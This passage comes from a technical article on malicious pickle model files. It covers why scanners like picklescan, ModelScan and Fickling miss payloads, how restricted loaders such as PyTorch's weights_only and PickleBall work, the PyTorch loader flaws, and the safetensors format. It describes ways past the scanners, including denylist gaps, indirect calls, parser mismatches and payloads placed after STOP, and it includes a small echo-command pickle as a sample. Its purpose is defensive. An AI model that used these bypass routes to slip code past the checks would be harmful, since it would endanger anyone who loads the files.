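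Fickling has had the same trouble with its own denylist. Versions before 0.1.6 lacked two modules, according to Mondoo, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) listed several more missing modules in January 2026. A month later, someone reported another way past the check. OSV's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (2026) described the analysis as working as intended and the remedy as adding a few modules to the list. That was probably correct, but the longer list had the same weakness.

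A pickle can also use permitted functions to call forbidden ones. GitLab's *GHSA-86cj-95qr-2p4f* (2025) describes a function inside PyTorch that a pickle could use to run code without picklescan detecting it. A scanner can't forbid everything in PyTorch, because legitimate models need parts of it. To test this weakness, Kellas and colleagues built a model that called forbidden functions only indirectly, and it passed two scanners.

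Even with a perfect list, a scanner would fail if it read the file differently from the loader. This is why picklescan failed on the broken pickle that ReversingLabs tested. In August 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) reported a parsing flaw that affected picklescan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanners. Scanners that share a method can share its flaws, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

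GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) describes another such difference. Files in PyTorch's older format begin with an identifying number. Picklescan looked for this number among the opcodes, while PyTorch got it by loading the first pickle, so an attacker could make the two disagree about whether a file was a PyTorch file. CIRCL's *GHSA-cc5p-54x3-hcf8* (2026) records that the flaw affected picklescan versions before 1.0.3.

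Fickling's translation into Python code can also introduce errors. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22612* (2026) found that the translation omitted some imports, so the safety analysis did not check them. GitLab's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026) reports another case, in which certain calls were missing and all five of Fickling's safety functions classified dangerous files as likely safe.

A later flaw arose because two checks that worked correctly alone shared a record of what they had already reported. Entries from the first check suppressed warnings from the second, the allowlist check. According to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14535*, `fickling.load` would then load the file and run its payload. Halo Security's *Trail of Bits Fickling Analysis Bypass Allows Unsafe Imports* lists versions 0.1.11 and earlier as affected. Version 0.1.13 appeared in November 2026.

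Picklescan and Fickling are open-source programs that many people test, and their developers publish and fix the flaws, so these advisories don't prove that the two are worse than other scanners. But scan results go out of date quickly. piwheels' *picklescan* page lists 20 versions between late February 2025 and early March 2026, so a scan report should state the scanner version, and a file that passed a year ago needs a new scan.

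### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 336 models. The 252 harmless ones came from 16 libraries and had at least 100 downloads a month. Of the 84 malicious ones, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. ModelScan examined the files without loading them. ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues developed, loads a file and records what it does, so it is suitable only for an isolated machine.

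| Scanner | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |

One sentence in the paper wrongly credits ModelScan with no false alarms, but the results table and another sentence both give 16.

Of the nine models that ModelScan missed, five used functions absent from its denylist. Three fetched a further payload during the load, which a static scan of the first file could not detect. The last had its payload after the first STOP opcode, where ModelScan stopped reading. A normal load stops there too, so this file would have been dangerous only if another program had loaded the rest. ModelTracer flagged only four system calls, which start programs, open network connections or change file permissions, so it missed payloads that only read or wrote files.

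The miss rates probably underestimate how often scanners miss new attacks. Nearly all the malicious models were collected because an earlier scanner had found them, and a model that every scanner had missed could not have been included. The harmless sample has a similar limitation, since the researchers chose popular models and relied partly on scanner results to confirm that they were harmless.

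### A classifier that counts opcodes

Ohayon and colleagues tried to avoid lists of names. Their classifier, SafePickle, calculates the share of each opcode type in a file and learns which mixtures are typical of malicious files. If a pickle has 200 opcodes and ten are REDUCE, the value for REDUCE is 0.05. The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and labelled them by translating each pickle into Python code and reading it.

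Their best version, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. These figures are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which it missed two malicious files and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. With a set that small, classifying even a couple of files differently would noticeably change the results.

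The paper's main comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. SafePickle scores 90.0, and Fickling, the best existing scanner, scores 62.8. But SafePickle's 90.0 appears to be an average of separate scores for malicious and harmless files, whereas the published figures for picklescan and ClamAV match their scores for malicious files alone. Calculated that way, SafePickle's score would be about 82, still well ahead of Fickling's but by a smaller margin.

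The classifier did worse on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained it on their own files and tested it on the PickleBall collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones, which means it would have flagged about 100 of 255. Picklescan, an older tool, did better on the same collection, catching 97.2% of the malicious files and passing 92.5% of the harmless ones.

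The results for ModelScan are hard to believe. Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless file in both collections, yet Kellas and colleagues found only 16 false alarms on nearly the same PickleBall files. The gap seems too large to be explained by a slightly different selection of models. It probably comes from differences in the version of the program or in how the researchers counted its warnings. The ModelScan scores from Ohayon and colleagues are a poor basis for choosing a scanner.

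In 2025 Liu and colleagues built more than 20 malicious models that existing scanners failed to classify correctly. Ohayon and colleagues recreated nine of them, and SafePickle detected all nine. It also caught five real malicious files, of which picklescan and ModelScan each caught four. One of the five was a joblib file from Hugging Face that ran a system command when someone loaded it. Its import list matched that of a typical scikit-learn model, so a person who compared only the visible imports would have missed it too.

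However, SafePickle ignores names, so it cannot distinguish a pickle that prints a message from one that passes the same message to `os.system`. A single added call also has little effect on the opcode proportions in a large model, since five extra opcodes among 9,000 change them by less than 0.1%. The researchers leave for future work how well SafePickle resists attackers who deliberately adjust those proportions. It may be useful alongside a scanner that checks names, but the cross-test gives little reason to rely on it alone.

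### What a clean result and a warning justify

The value of a scan depends on how likely the file was to be malicious beforehand. The calculation below applies ModelScan's rates from the PickleBall test to two cases. The first is a random recent upload to Hugging Face, using the rate of malicious files Ali and Case found in spring 2026. The second is a file from an unknown sender, using a one-in-ten chance that it is malicious, chosen for illustration.

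| Chance that the file is malicious | After a warning | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,600 | about 1 in 180 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 6 in 10 | about 1 in 80 |

For the random upload, nearly all warnings are false alarms, because harmless files are so much more common than malicious ones. Ohayon and colleagues say that about 98% of the files that Hugging Face labels unsafe are harmless. The flair model from the previous section, for example, is harmless but has highlighted imports. A warning therefore doesn't justify accusing the publisher of an attack, but it does justify leaving the file unloaded until someone has found the flagged import in the disassembly, read its arguments and worked out why the library needs it.

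A clean result means that one version of a scanner found no forbidden name in the parts of the file it could read. Scanning is useful for discarding known malware from thousands of downloads, but it is weak protection against an attacker who has chosen a particular victim. Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling are free, so the attacker can test a file and change it until all three scanners pass it. Against such an attacker, the figure of 1 in 80 is far too optimistic. A clean scan alone isn't enough reason to load a stranger's pickle on a machine with passwords or customer data.

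A manual inspection can justify more confidence than a clean scan. Suppose the recipient has found every pickle, the disassembler has reached the end of each one without an error, and the only imports are the few that a state dict needs. A hidden call would then require a flaw in one of those imported functions or a difference in how the disassembler and the loader read the file. If the recipient can't explain one of the imports, they shouldn't load the file.

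## Loading a pickle with restrictions

A restricted loader checks each name in a pickle against an allowlist during the load and stops with an error if a name isn't on the list. A person can make the same comparison by reading a disassembly, but the restricted loader also executes the opcodes, so the check and the load can't interpret the file differently. PyTorch has loaded files this way by default since version 2.6. Its developers still advise against loading untrusted files, and two serious flaws in the loader illustrate the risk.

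### Why `find_class` is the place to refuse

The unpickler can't call a function named in a pickle until `find_class` has turned that name into an object on the stack. If `find_class` raises an exception instead, the load ends before REDUCE or another opcode can call the function.

`find_class` can refuse a request before the import and the call. A check at REDUCE would also come before the call, but after the import, which runs the module's top-level code. Python raises the audit event for pickles inside `find_class`, but a program that replaces the method fully controls what the pickle receives.

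### The restricted loader in Python's documentation

Python's developers give a short example of such a replacement. This is a slightly condensed version, applied to the `echo` pickle:

```python
import builtins, io, pickle

ALLOWED = {"slice", "set", "range", "frozenset", "complex"}

class RestrictedUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if module == "builtins" and name in ALLOWED:
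            return getattr(builtins, name)
        raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} is forbidden")

data = b"cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR."
RestrictedUnpickler(io.BytesIO(data)).load()
```

`RestrictedUnpickler` inherits the whole pickle machine and changes only the lookup. The load proceeds as follows:

1. The machine reads the first opcode, GLOBAL, with the names `os` and `system`.
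2. It calls `find_class("os", "system")`.
3. The module is not `builtins`, so the method raises an error.
4. The load ends with the message `os.system is forbidden`.

The shell never starts, and the machine doesn't run the other five opcodes. The developers' second handwritten pickle uses `eval`, which is in `builtins` but isn't one of the five permitted names, so the loader refuses it too. A list that contains 1, 2 and `range(15)` loads normally.

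A restricted load stops when the pickle refers to a function that isn't on the allowlist, but any permitted calls before that point have already run. This is much less worrying than an error from an ordinary load, because only functions on the allowlist can have run.

The example is far too strict for models. It rejects `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and `OrderedDict`, so it can't load even the dictionary with two zeros from the previous section. It also rejects some data that it seems to allow, such as a set saved in protocol 2. Python saves the set under the old module name `__builtin__`, which the standard `find_class` translates, but the replacement compares it directly with `builtins` and raises an error. This mistake is inconvenient but safe, because a file can't use a name that the programmer forgot to put on an allowlist, whereas it can use one missing from a denylist.

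### An allowlist is only as safe as its entries

`find_class` receives the names of a function and its module, but not the arguments for the call. Adding a function to the list therefore lets a file call it with any arguments. `range` does little harm whatever its arguments are, but a function that reads a weights file, like the one in the imaginary library from the section on opcodes, could open any file the user can read.

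Trail of Bits reviewed published attacks on pickle and drew up four conditions for a safe entry. The imported object must not be able to:

- run code in any form, including Python source and shell commands
- read or change the attributes or items of other objects
- import further objects, or return references to objects that Python has already loaded
- start another deserialization, such as a pickle inside the pickle

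The company concluded that a pickle can't carry an exploit if all its imports meet these conditions. `eval` fails them, and `getattr` breaks the rule about attributes. A pickle that can read attributes may be able to get from a permitted object to one that isn't on the list. A function that loads another file may use the unrestricted pickle loader, in which case the allowlist doesn't apply to that file.

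Allowing a whole module is riskier than allowing a few names from it, because Python modules usually import other modules, and outside code can often reach those through the first one. A programmer who allows everything in a large library may therefore also allow parts of the standard library they never considered.

Programmers' own restricted loaders have failed in these ways before. According to a summary by Kellas and colleagues, Nan-Jung Huang and colleagues catalogued the mistakes in 2022 and developed attacks that exploit them. When loaders blocked chained attribute lookups and indexing, the attackers had to go back to searching the allowlist by hand for a useful function. A short allowlist of exact names can therefore be good protection if someone has read it carefully.

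### PyTorch's own pickle machine

PyTorch's developers built their restricted loader by writing a second pickle machine in Python, based on the readable version in the standard library, rather than by replacing `find_class`. In PyTorch 2.6.0, the loader handles 34 of the 68 opcodes and stops with an error at any other. The missing opcodes include INST and OBJ, the two old opcodes that can call functions, and STACK_GLOBAL, which newer pickles use for imports. POP is also missing, so the loader can't load a pickle that makes a call and then discards the result.

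At a GLOBAL opcode, the loader takes these steps:

1. It reads the module and object names, and translates old Python 2 names into current ones.
2. It stops if the module is `sys`, `os`, `posix` or `nt`, even if the user has tried to allow something from it.
3. It looks for the full name in PyTorch's built-in list.
4. If the name isn't there, it looks in the list of the user's own additions.
5. If neither list contains the name, it stops with an error that includes the name.

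Both lists are dictionaries that map names to objects already in memory. A name in the file can select one of those objects, but it can't make Python import a module. Even some of PyTorch's own tensor types don't load until the user's script imports the part of PyTorch that defines them.

The list of blocked modules includes `posix` and `nt` because `os.system` is defined in `posix` on Linux and macOS, and in `nt` on Windows. The `echo` example fails at the second step.

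Besides the names given in the previous section, the built-in list contains a few general Python types such as `set`, `complex` and `bytearray`, but no NumPy functions. According to a comment in the code, NumPy functions are left out because PyTorch's developers don't control what they do.

Several other opcodes have checks of their own. These are the ones in version 2.6.0:

| Opcode | What the loader requires |
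|---|---|
| NEWOBJ | a class from one of the lists |
| REDUCE | a function or class from one of the lists |
| BUILD | a tensor, a parameter, an `OrderedDict` or an instance of a listed class |
| APPEND, APPENDS | an ordinary Python list to add to |
| SETITEM, SETITEMS | nothing |
| BINPERSID | a reference to a block of stored numbers |

The check at REDUCE is needed even though GLOBAL refuses every unlisted function, because a permitted call can return another callable and leave it on the stack. The ordinary machine would let the next REDUCE call that object, but PyTorch's loader first checks it against the lists. The loader lacked a check at SETITEM and SETITEMS, which later turned out to be a serious mistake.

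### From an option to the default

PyTorch 1.13 introduced the restricted loader in late 2022. The commit message, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, described it as a response to the code execution that ordinary pickle loading allows. The developers left it off by default, so for about two years users had to add `weights_only=True` to each call to `torch.load` or set an environment variable that turned it on everywhere.

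Version 2.6 made the restricted loader the default for `torch.load`. According to PyTorch, this default applies only if the program doesn't pass its own `pickle_module`, an argument that replaces Python's pickle module with another one. Setting `weights_only=True` explicitly is still worthwhile, because the same script may later run with an older version of PyTorch.

Two environment variables affect programs whose source code the user can't easily change:

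- `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns on the restricted loader for every `torch.load` call, even if the program has switched it off.
- `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns it off wherever the program hasn't chosen a setting.

The first variable is useful with a library such as flair, which disables the protection for its own models. Setting it blocks malicious files, but it also stops flair's own models from loading. It has no effect on libraries that call `pickle.load` or `joblib.load` directly. The second is worth checking for on any shared server, because someone may have set it to get an old script working, and it removes the default protection from every script that inherits it.

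### What to do after a refusal

When the loader refuses a file, the error message names the function or class and suggests two ways to load the file anyway. The first, and more dangerous, is to set `weights_only` to `False`, which the message says "will likely succeed". The message also warns that this can run arbitrary code and that the user should do it only with a trusted source, but someone in a hurry may well try the first suggestion anyway.

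It is better to look at the refused name before deciding what to do. A name from NumPy or from the library that produced the model is probably there for a legitimate reason. A function that runs commands or opens network connections does not belong in a model file, and the user should not load a file that refers to one.

| Choice | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| save the model again as a state dict | someone who can load the original | that person's machine runs whatever is in the file |
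| allow one reviewed class or function | a review of its code | the file can use it with any arguments |
| set `weights_only=False` | one changed word | **the file can call any function that Python can import** |

Saving the model again is the best solution when the publisher does it, because the publisher already has the model in memory and doesn't need to load a stranger's file. The publisher can save `model.state_dict()` instead of `model`, and the recipient then supplies the code for the network's layers. Sometimes a smaller change is enough, such as converting a checkpoint's best accuracy from a NumPy number to an ordinary Python one. A recipient who does the conversion must first load the original without restrictions. This is as dangerous as any other unrestricted load, so it should be done on an isolated machine.

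To allow a class, the user imports it and adds it to the list. Suppose a model contains a small class called `LabelMap` from a library that the user already has:

```python
import torch
from mylibrary import LabelMap

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([LabelMap]):
    model = torch.load("model.pth", weights_only=True)
```

The addition applies only inside the `with` block. The alternative, `torch.serialization.add_safe_globals`, keeps the class on the list until the program ends or someone removes it, so every later file can use it. That makes it a poor choice for a long-running server that loads models from many people.

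A reviewer should read the class's `__new__`, `__init__` and `__setstate__` methods and anything they call, because the pickle's author can choose both the arguments used to create an instance and the state then restored to it. If the addition is a function, the reviewer should ask what it does with the worst possible arguments. Trail of Bits' four conditions are a good checklist for this.

The import line can also be a risk, because importing a module runs its top-level code. PyTorch's loader never imports modules, but the user's script does. If `mylibrary` is a well-known package that the user already relies on, this adds no risk. If it is a Python file from the same repository as the suspicious model, the script runs the stranger's code before `torch.load` begins.

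The loader stops at the first unlisted name, so a user who adds that name may get another error for the next. Adding each reported name until the errors stop is almost the same as switching the protection off. `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` lists the names in advance, so the user can see how much they would be allowing, but it misses types that the pickle creates during the load. PyTorch's developers give NumPy's number types as an example. The loader can still refuse a class such as `Float32DType` after the user has allowed every reported name, and that class then needs its own entry.

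Setting `weights_only=False` turns the protection off, so the file can do everything an ordinary pickle can. PyTorch's developers still recommend this setting for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object, because such an object may need dozens of classes. This is reasonable for a checkpoint that a team saved itself and has kept under its control. If a stranger's file needs dozens of unfamiliar classes, that is a reason to ask for a state dict or look for another model.

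### How many models the loader refuses

Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader would refuse. They started with the 1,500 most downloaded of 4,553 such repositories and excluded 74 because a model failed to download or their tool couldn't trace it. They then extracted the remaining models' imports with Fickling and compared them with PyTorch's list.

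The researchers compared names without loading the files, so the figure leaves out files that fail for other reasons, such as an unsupported opcode. The figure may also overstate the inconvenience, because the survey counted every file with the extension `.bin` as a model. That would include settings files such as `training_args.bin`, and a loader's refusal to open one of those need not stop anyone from using the model's weights.

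Only 36 functions and classes accounted for all 219 repositories, and a few from NumPy and Transformers made up most of the occurrences. PyTorch's developers could therefore reduce refusals with a fairly short addition to the list. But they would have to vouch for functions that other people maintain, which they chose not to do with NumPy.

Refusals are much more frequent for libraries that save whole objects. When Kellas and colleagues tried the restricted loader on the 252 harmless models from their scanner test, it accepted every model from 12 libraries and none from flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 or YOLOv11, refusing 95 models (37.7%) in total. The researchers had sought out libraries with their own model classes, so the 15.4% is a better guide for a typical user, but a YOLO user should expect a refusal nearly every time.

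The same loader blocked all 84 malicious models in that test, including the nine that ModelScan had missed.

### The 2025 flaw: a route around the restricted loader

In April 2025 the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) reported that a file could run code even when the user had set `weights_only=True`. The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32434, is rated "critical", the highest severity level, and affects every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1. Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba Cloud, who discovered it, pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe.

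The advisory doesn't explain the cause. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, Zhou and Song (2025) traced it to TorchScript, the PyTorch format that includes a model's code. `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript files when `weights_only` was on, and weaknesses in the TorchScript engine let the two researchers run code.

Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report for the Linux distribution Fedora, contains a different explanation. A commenter, Alexander Lent, examined the fix and attributed the flaw to PyTorch's very old tar format. PyTorch could load tar files only in the unsafe way, and it did so despite the setting. The fix added a check that stops this.

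The two accounts name different formats, and there may have been more than one way around the restrictions, but the underlying mistake is the same in both. `torch.load` supports several file formats, and the restricted pickle machine protected only some of them. An attacker could use a format that bypassed the allowlist instead of looking for a dangerous function on it.

Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, so every version that restricts loading by default includes the fix. The people still at risk use an older version and have turned the setting on by hand. One of them asked on PyTorch's developer forum, in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, how to add the fix to a version they couldn't upgrade. Someone replied that fixing such an old version hardly made sense, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should do in general. This matches the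 official warning, but PyTorch would have little need for a restricted loader if everyone followed that warning.

### The 2026 flaw: permitted opcodes that corrupt memory

Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which was in the restricted pickle machine itself. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader let SETITEM and SETITEMS put values into objects that weren't dictionaries, and it didn't check that a block of stored numbers was as long as the file declared.

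In version 2.6.0, the loader checks for APPEND that the object on the stack is an ordinary list, but for SETITEM it assigns a key and value to whatever object is there without checking its type. If the object is a dictionary, Python handles the assignment safely. But a tensor describes a block of raw memory, and assigning to it writes numbers into that memory. If the description doesn't match the real block, a write can overwrite data belonging to another part of the program.

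This is memory corruption. It often just crashes the program, but an attacker who controls what gets overwritten can sometimes use it to run code. No forbidden function appears in the file, so neither an allowlist nor a disassembly's list of imports would catch the attack. The flaw is in the permitted operations themselves, an example of the remaining danger mentioned at the end of the previous section.

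The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and says it could potentially lead to code execution, which is more cautious than the wording for the 2025 flaw. Version 2.10.0 fixed it, and *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists the same version. Anyone who relies on `weights_only` should therefore use PyTorch 2.10.0 or later. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no later published flaw that lets a file run code through the restricted loader.

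Users should check their version themselves by printing `torch.__version__`, because automated warnings may not work. The 2025 advisory lists the affected package as `torch`, the name people use to install PyTorch. The 2026 advisory lists it as `pytorch`, and gives 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 as the only affected versions. A tool that compares installed packages with the 2026 entry might find no match on a machine with PyTorch 2.9.

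### Why PyTorch still warns against untrusted files

On 27 October 2025, between the two flaws, PyTorch's developers added a list of limits to their documentation. They state that `weights_only=True` gives an attacker fewer ways to run code but doesn't protect against denial of service, in which a file makes a program crash or use up the machine's resources. For example, a very small file can describe an array too large for the computer's memory. The developers also try to prevent memory corruption but don't promise that they have succeeded.

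Even a load that finishes safely can produce data that causes trouble later. The developers' example is a sparse tensor, which saves space by storing only some of its values and their positions. If a file contains a position outside the tensor and the user's program relies on it, the program may read or write the wrong memory. The restricted loader now checks the positions in every sparse tensor it loads, according to PyTorch's *torch.load* reference page. The check can be slow with large checkpoints, and it doesn't cover sparse tensors that the user's code builds after the load.

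The same page begins with a warning: "Never load data from an untrusted source." The warning covers the restricted default too. The restricted loader blocks the simple attacks that make up nearly all known malicious pickles, and it causes most users no inconvenience. But its developers have seen it fail twice, and an attacker with a valuable target may know of a flaw that they don't. On a machine with customer data, `weights_only=True` is a sensible minimum for any PyTorch file, but it isn't enough protection on its own when the file comes from a stranger.

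### Fickling's allowlist for ordinary pickle calls

`weights_only` works only with `torch.load`. For programs that call Python's pickle module directly, Trail of Bits added a similar protection to Fickling. The user puts these lines at the very beginning of a program:

```python
import fickling
fickling.hook.activate_safe_ml_environment()
```

Fickling can replace the normal pickle loader with one that checks every import against an allowlist and raises an exception if a name isn't on it. A library that made its own reference to the original `pickle.load` before the replacement may keep using the original. The user can turn the protection on and off in different parts of a program, or add names to the allowlist for a model that needs them.

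Trail of Bits built the list from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. Most of the files used the same few imports. The researchers reviewed those imports by hand and kept the harmless ones. In a test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and accepted 99% of the clean ones.

The test was fairly easy for both malicious and clean files. The researchers made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean ones, so each could be detected by an import that wasn't on the allowlist. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, like the files used to build the allowlist. The 99% therefore indicates how well the list covers popular models, and models from unusual libraries are likely to be refused more often.

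The company showed the advantage of allowlists over denylists by uploading its own pickle to Hugging Face. The pickle used a function to load a different model from the internet, and the site's scanners did not flag it. An allowlist blocks such a function even if nobody thought to ban it.

People have to maintain Fickling's list, and the program has had serious flaws, including the one in which two checks interfered with each other. Users should install the newest version and test the protection on a harmless pickle that calls `print` before relying on it.

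### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

Adding functions to a single allowlist lets more models load but makes the list less safe. Kellas and colleagues tried to avoid this tradeoff with PickleBall, which creates a separate allowlist for each library from the library's source code. They reason that a benign pickle contains only what Python needs to rebuild the model and its parts. A payload's functions aren't needed for that, so they shouldn't appear on the list.

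PickleBall begins with the class of the model that the user expects to load. It reads the source code without running it and applies two rules:

- If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns, and then examines the types of its arguments and of any saved state.
- Otherwise it permits the class itself, and then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes.

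PickleBall repeats this for every class it discovers until none are left. In the researchers' hypothetical library, a `Model` has one attribute, a `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall first permits `Model`, then reaches `Tensor` through the attribute and permits `read_weights_to_tensor`. It never reaches `os.system`, because nothing in the class definitions leads to it.

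The result is two lists, one of names that a pickle may import and a shorter one of functions that it may call. The distinction matters because PickleBall often permits too many imports, since Python's flexible types make it hard to tell what an attribute can contain. For the 16 libraries in the test, it allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports, although the models used at most 63, but only 61 to 64 calls. A class that is only on the import list can be referenced or used to create an empty object, which is much less useful to an attacker.

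PickleBall can also permit too little, for example when a program adds a new kind of attribute after creating the model. Its loader therefore replaces an unlisted import with a dummy object and raises an error only if something later uses the dummy. Many flair models contain details of their training that aren't needed for predictions, and they work normally when dummies replace those details.

The researchers counted a harmless model as a success if it loaded and gave the same prediction as with ordinary pickle. For the restricted PyTorch loader, they tested whether the model loaded with the default list.

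| Library | Harmless models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| the other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

All of PickleBall's gains come from the four libraries that PyTorch's loader rejects completely. PickleBall still rejected 44 of the 63 YOLO models, mainly because the files use inconsistent names. A file may refer to a class as `models.common.Conv` when PickleBall has listed it as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. The two MeloTTS models failed because they load another pickle while making a prediction, and that pickle called a function that wasn't on PickleBall's list.

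PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models with each of the 16 sets of lists. This is good evidence that it stops the kinds of attacks people have found so far, which call functions no model needs, but weak evidence that it would stop an attack designed to evade it, because none of the 84 models was made for that purpose.

Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that PickleBall doesn't prevent an attacker from calling permitted functions in an unexpected order or with harmful arguments. Attackers have long used the same idea against other software, assembling an exploit from pieces of the program's own code. The researchers knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's restricted loader, and they leave open whether one is possible. The tool PickleCloak searches libraries for functions that get a file past scanners, but its developers had not applied it to allowlists.

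Loading with PickleBall took 2.62% longer on average, with a median difference of 0.42 milliseconds. The baseline was the Python version of the pickle machine, but ordinary programs use the faster C version. The slowdown for users is therefore probably larger, though the comparison doesn't show by how much. Producing the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the user has to repeat this only when the library changes.

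PickleBall also requires more preparation than the other loaders. The user has to know which library and class the model should belong to, and has to trust that library. For five of the 16 libraries, the researchers changed up to about 100 lines of source code by hand because their analysis tool couldn't read some newer Python features. They also reused PyTorch's allowlist for classes built on its basic model class.

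PickleBall offers little over `weights_only` for loading a state dict, because `weights_only` permits fewer functions and is already part of PyTorch. It is more useful to a team that regularly loads models from a library such as flair and would otherwise have to turn `weights_only` off. Library developers could publish the lists with each release, as Kellas and colleagues suggest, so that users would not have to generate them.

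## Replacing pickle, isolating the load and checking a file's origin

A restricted loader has to check every function that a pickle file references. Safetensors, the format Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, doesn't let a file reference functions, so it is the better choice wherever a publisher offers it. If a model exists only as a pickle, someone can convert it, but they have to load it first, and they should do that on an isolated machine.

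### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

Take a tensor named `weight` with two rows and two columns, containing the numbers 1 to 4. In the type float32 each number takes four bytes, so there are 16 bytes of data. The header is:

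```json
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

This text has 62 characters. The format permits spaces at the end, and two of them bring the header to 64 bytes. The complete file then has 88 bytes:

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | header length: 64, or 40 in hexadecimal, lowest byte first |
| 8–71 | the JSON text and two spaces | header |
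| 72–75 | 00 00 80 3F | 1.0 |
| 76–79 | 00 00 00 40 | 2.0 |
| 80–83 | 00 00 40 40 | 3.0 |
| 84–87 | 00 00 80 40 | 4.0 |

To load the tensor, a program reads the length and parses the next 64 bytes as JSON. It checks that the tensor's size, 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes, matches the distance between the two offsets. The offsets are relative to position 72, where the data starts, so the program reads bytes 72 to 87 as two rows of two numbers.

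The equivalent pickle has to import `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and call it with REDUCE. A safetensors loader already contains the code for building a tensor, and the file supplies only sizes and values. An attacker could name the tensor `os.system`, but the loader would just create a tensor with that name. If the attacker replaced `F32` with `os.system`, the load would fail because it isn't a number type.

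A few more rules guard against deliberately malformed files. The header can't exceed 100 MB. The tensors' data can't overlap or leave gaps, and the last tensor must end where the file ends. The loader's source code on docs.rs has a specific error for files that break this last rule. Because every number must be present in the file, a tiny file can't make the loader reserve memory for an enormous array.

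### What the format can't store

Safetensors can't store arbitrary Python objects. Besides tensors, a file can hold only pairs of strings, in an optional header entry called `__metadata__`. For a checkpoint like Inkawhich's, the parameters and the optimizer's arrays can go into a safetensors file, but the learning rate and the number of completed passes need a separate JSON file. The code for the network's layers also has to come from somewhere else, which creates another risk.

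The format also can't record that two tensors share memory. If one tensor is a view of every other number in another, as in PyTorch's example, either the saving program has to write the shared numbers twice or the loading code has to make the two tensors share memory again.

These are small inconveniences for most neural networks. A scikit-learn model in a joblib file is harder to convert, because it may consist of Python objects rather than named arrays, and it then has no simple safetensors equivalent.

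### The security audit

In March 2023 two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week looking for flaws in the safetensors library, at the request of the research group EleutherAI. In *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) listed ten findings and rated none high, three medium, three low and three informational, leaving one unrated. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the consultants found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

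One finding was that the loader ignored any data after the last tensor. Someone could therefore append a second model in another format, and two programs could read the same file as two different models. A scanner might check one while the user loaded the other. The consultants demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that is also a zip archive of four such files. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject files with extra data.

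Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. It kept support for tensors with no elements because PyTorch produces them. It also kept JSON, although Dahlgren and colleagues recommended switching to a custom binary header in the long term. JSON parsers handle some details differently. If a name appears twice, for example, Hugging Face's loader rejects the file, while Python's built-in parser silently keeps the last entry. An unofficial safetensors reader might therefore load different tensors from the same file, which is a good reason to use the official library.

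A one-week review of a 2023 version is weak evidence about code that developers have added since. The vulnerability database Snyk lists no known security problems in the latest version of the package, but there may be problems that nobody has reported. The design of safetensors is a stronger reason to trust it, because a parser for a short list of sizes has far fewer places for a mistake than an interpreter that can call any function. The library is also written in Rust, a language that checks memory accesses, so several of the flaws found in the audit would have crashed a program rather than corrupted its memory.

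In April 2026, safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the company's site and mentions work with PyTorch's developers that may bring it into PyTorch.

### GGUF and other formats without pickle

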